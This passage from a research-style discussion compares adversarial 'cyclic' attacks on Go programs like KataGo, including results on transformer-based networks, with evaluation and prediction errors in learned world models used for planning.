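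A later experiment suggests that a network's architecture still affects how vulnerable it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Both networks played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed network in 23.9%. This is a large improvement, but nobody retrained the adversary against the mixed network, and retrained adversaries defeated the other defenses.

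Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million games between strong human players instead of on self-play. The convolutional network still lost heavily, which is evidence that self-play isn't necessary for the flaw. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so both kinds of training may give a network too few of them to learn from. If so, independent teams can produce the same error without sharing any data, because large rings are rare in all of their datasets.

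KataGo itself has since adopted transformers, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, but no one appears to have published a test of cyclic attacks on the new networks.

### Differences from world models

KataGo's search applies the rules of Go exactly, so it always computes the correct position after a move. Its error is in evaluating that position. The closest parallel among the earlier experiments is the one by Sims and colleagues, in which policies failed because of wrong value estimates even though the dynamics were perfect. A world model can also predict the wrong outcome of an action.

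This difference may explain why more search helped KataGo but made plans worse on the Wall task of Tian and colleagues. In Go, a deep enough search reaches the capture, where the rules show that the evaluation was wrong. A longer search in a world model only produces more of the model's own predictions, and nothing in the search corrects them.

Board games can also test for errors about what follows an action, if the model has to learn the rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) attacks models that generate sequences of moves. At each turn, one of its attacks plays the legal move that makes the model give the most probability to an illegal reply. These errors are closer to a world model's than KataGo's are, because they concern which moves are possible.

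The cyclic adversary is also a separate player trained specifically to defeat KataGo, whereas adversarial plans arise without an opponent. KataGo's high win rate in ordinary games shows that a planner can have a serious flaw and rarely run into it until something searches for it.

Different teams trained the Go programs, but most used the method of AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned through self-play and combined a neural network with tree search. The transfer results therefore can't show whether planners trained by different methods would share the flaw. The members of a typical ensemble of world models share their training data, so they are probably even less independent than the Go programs.
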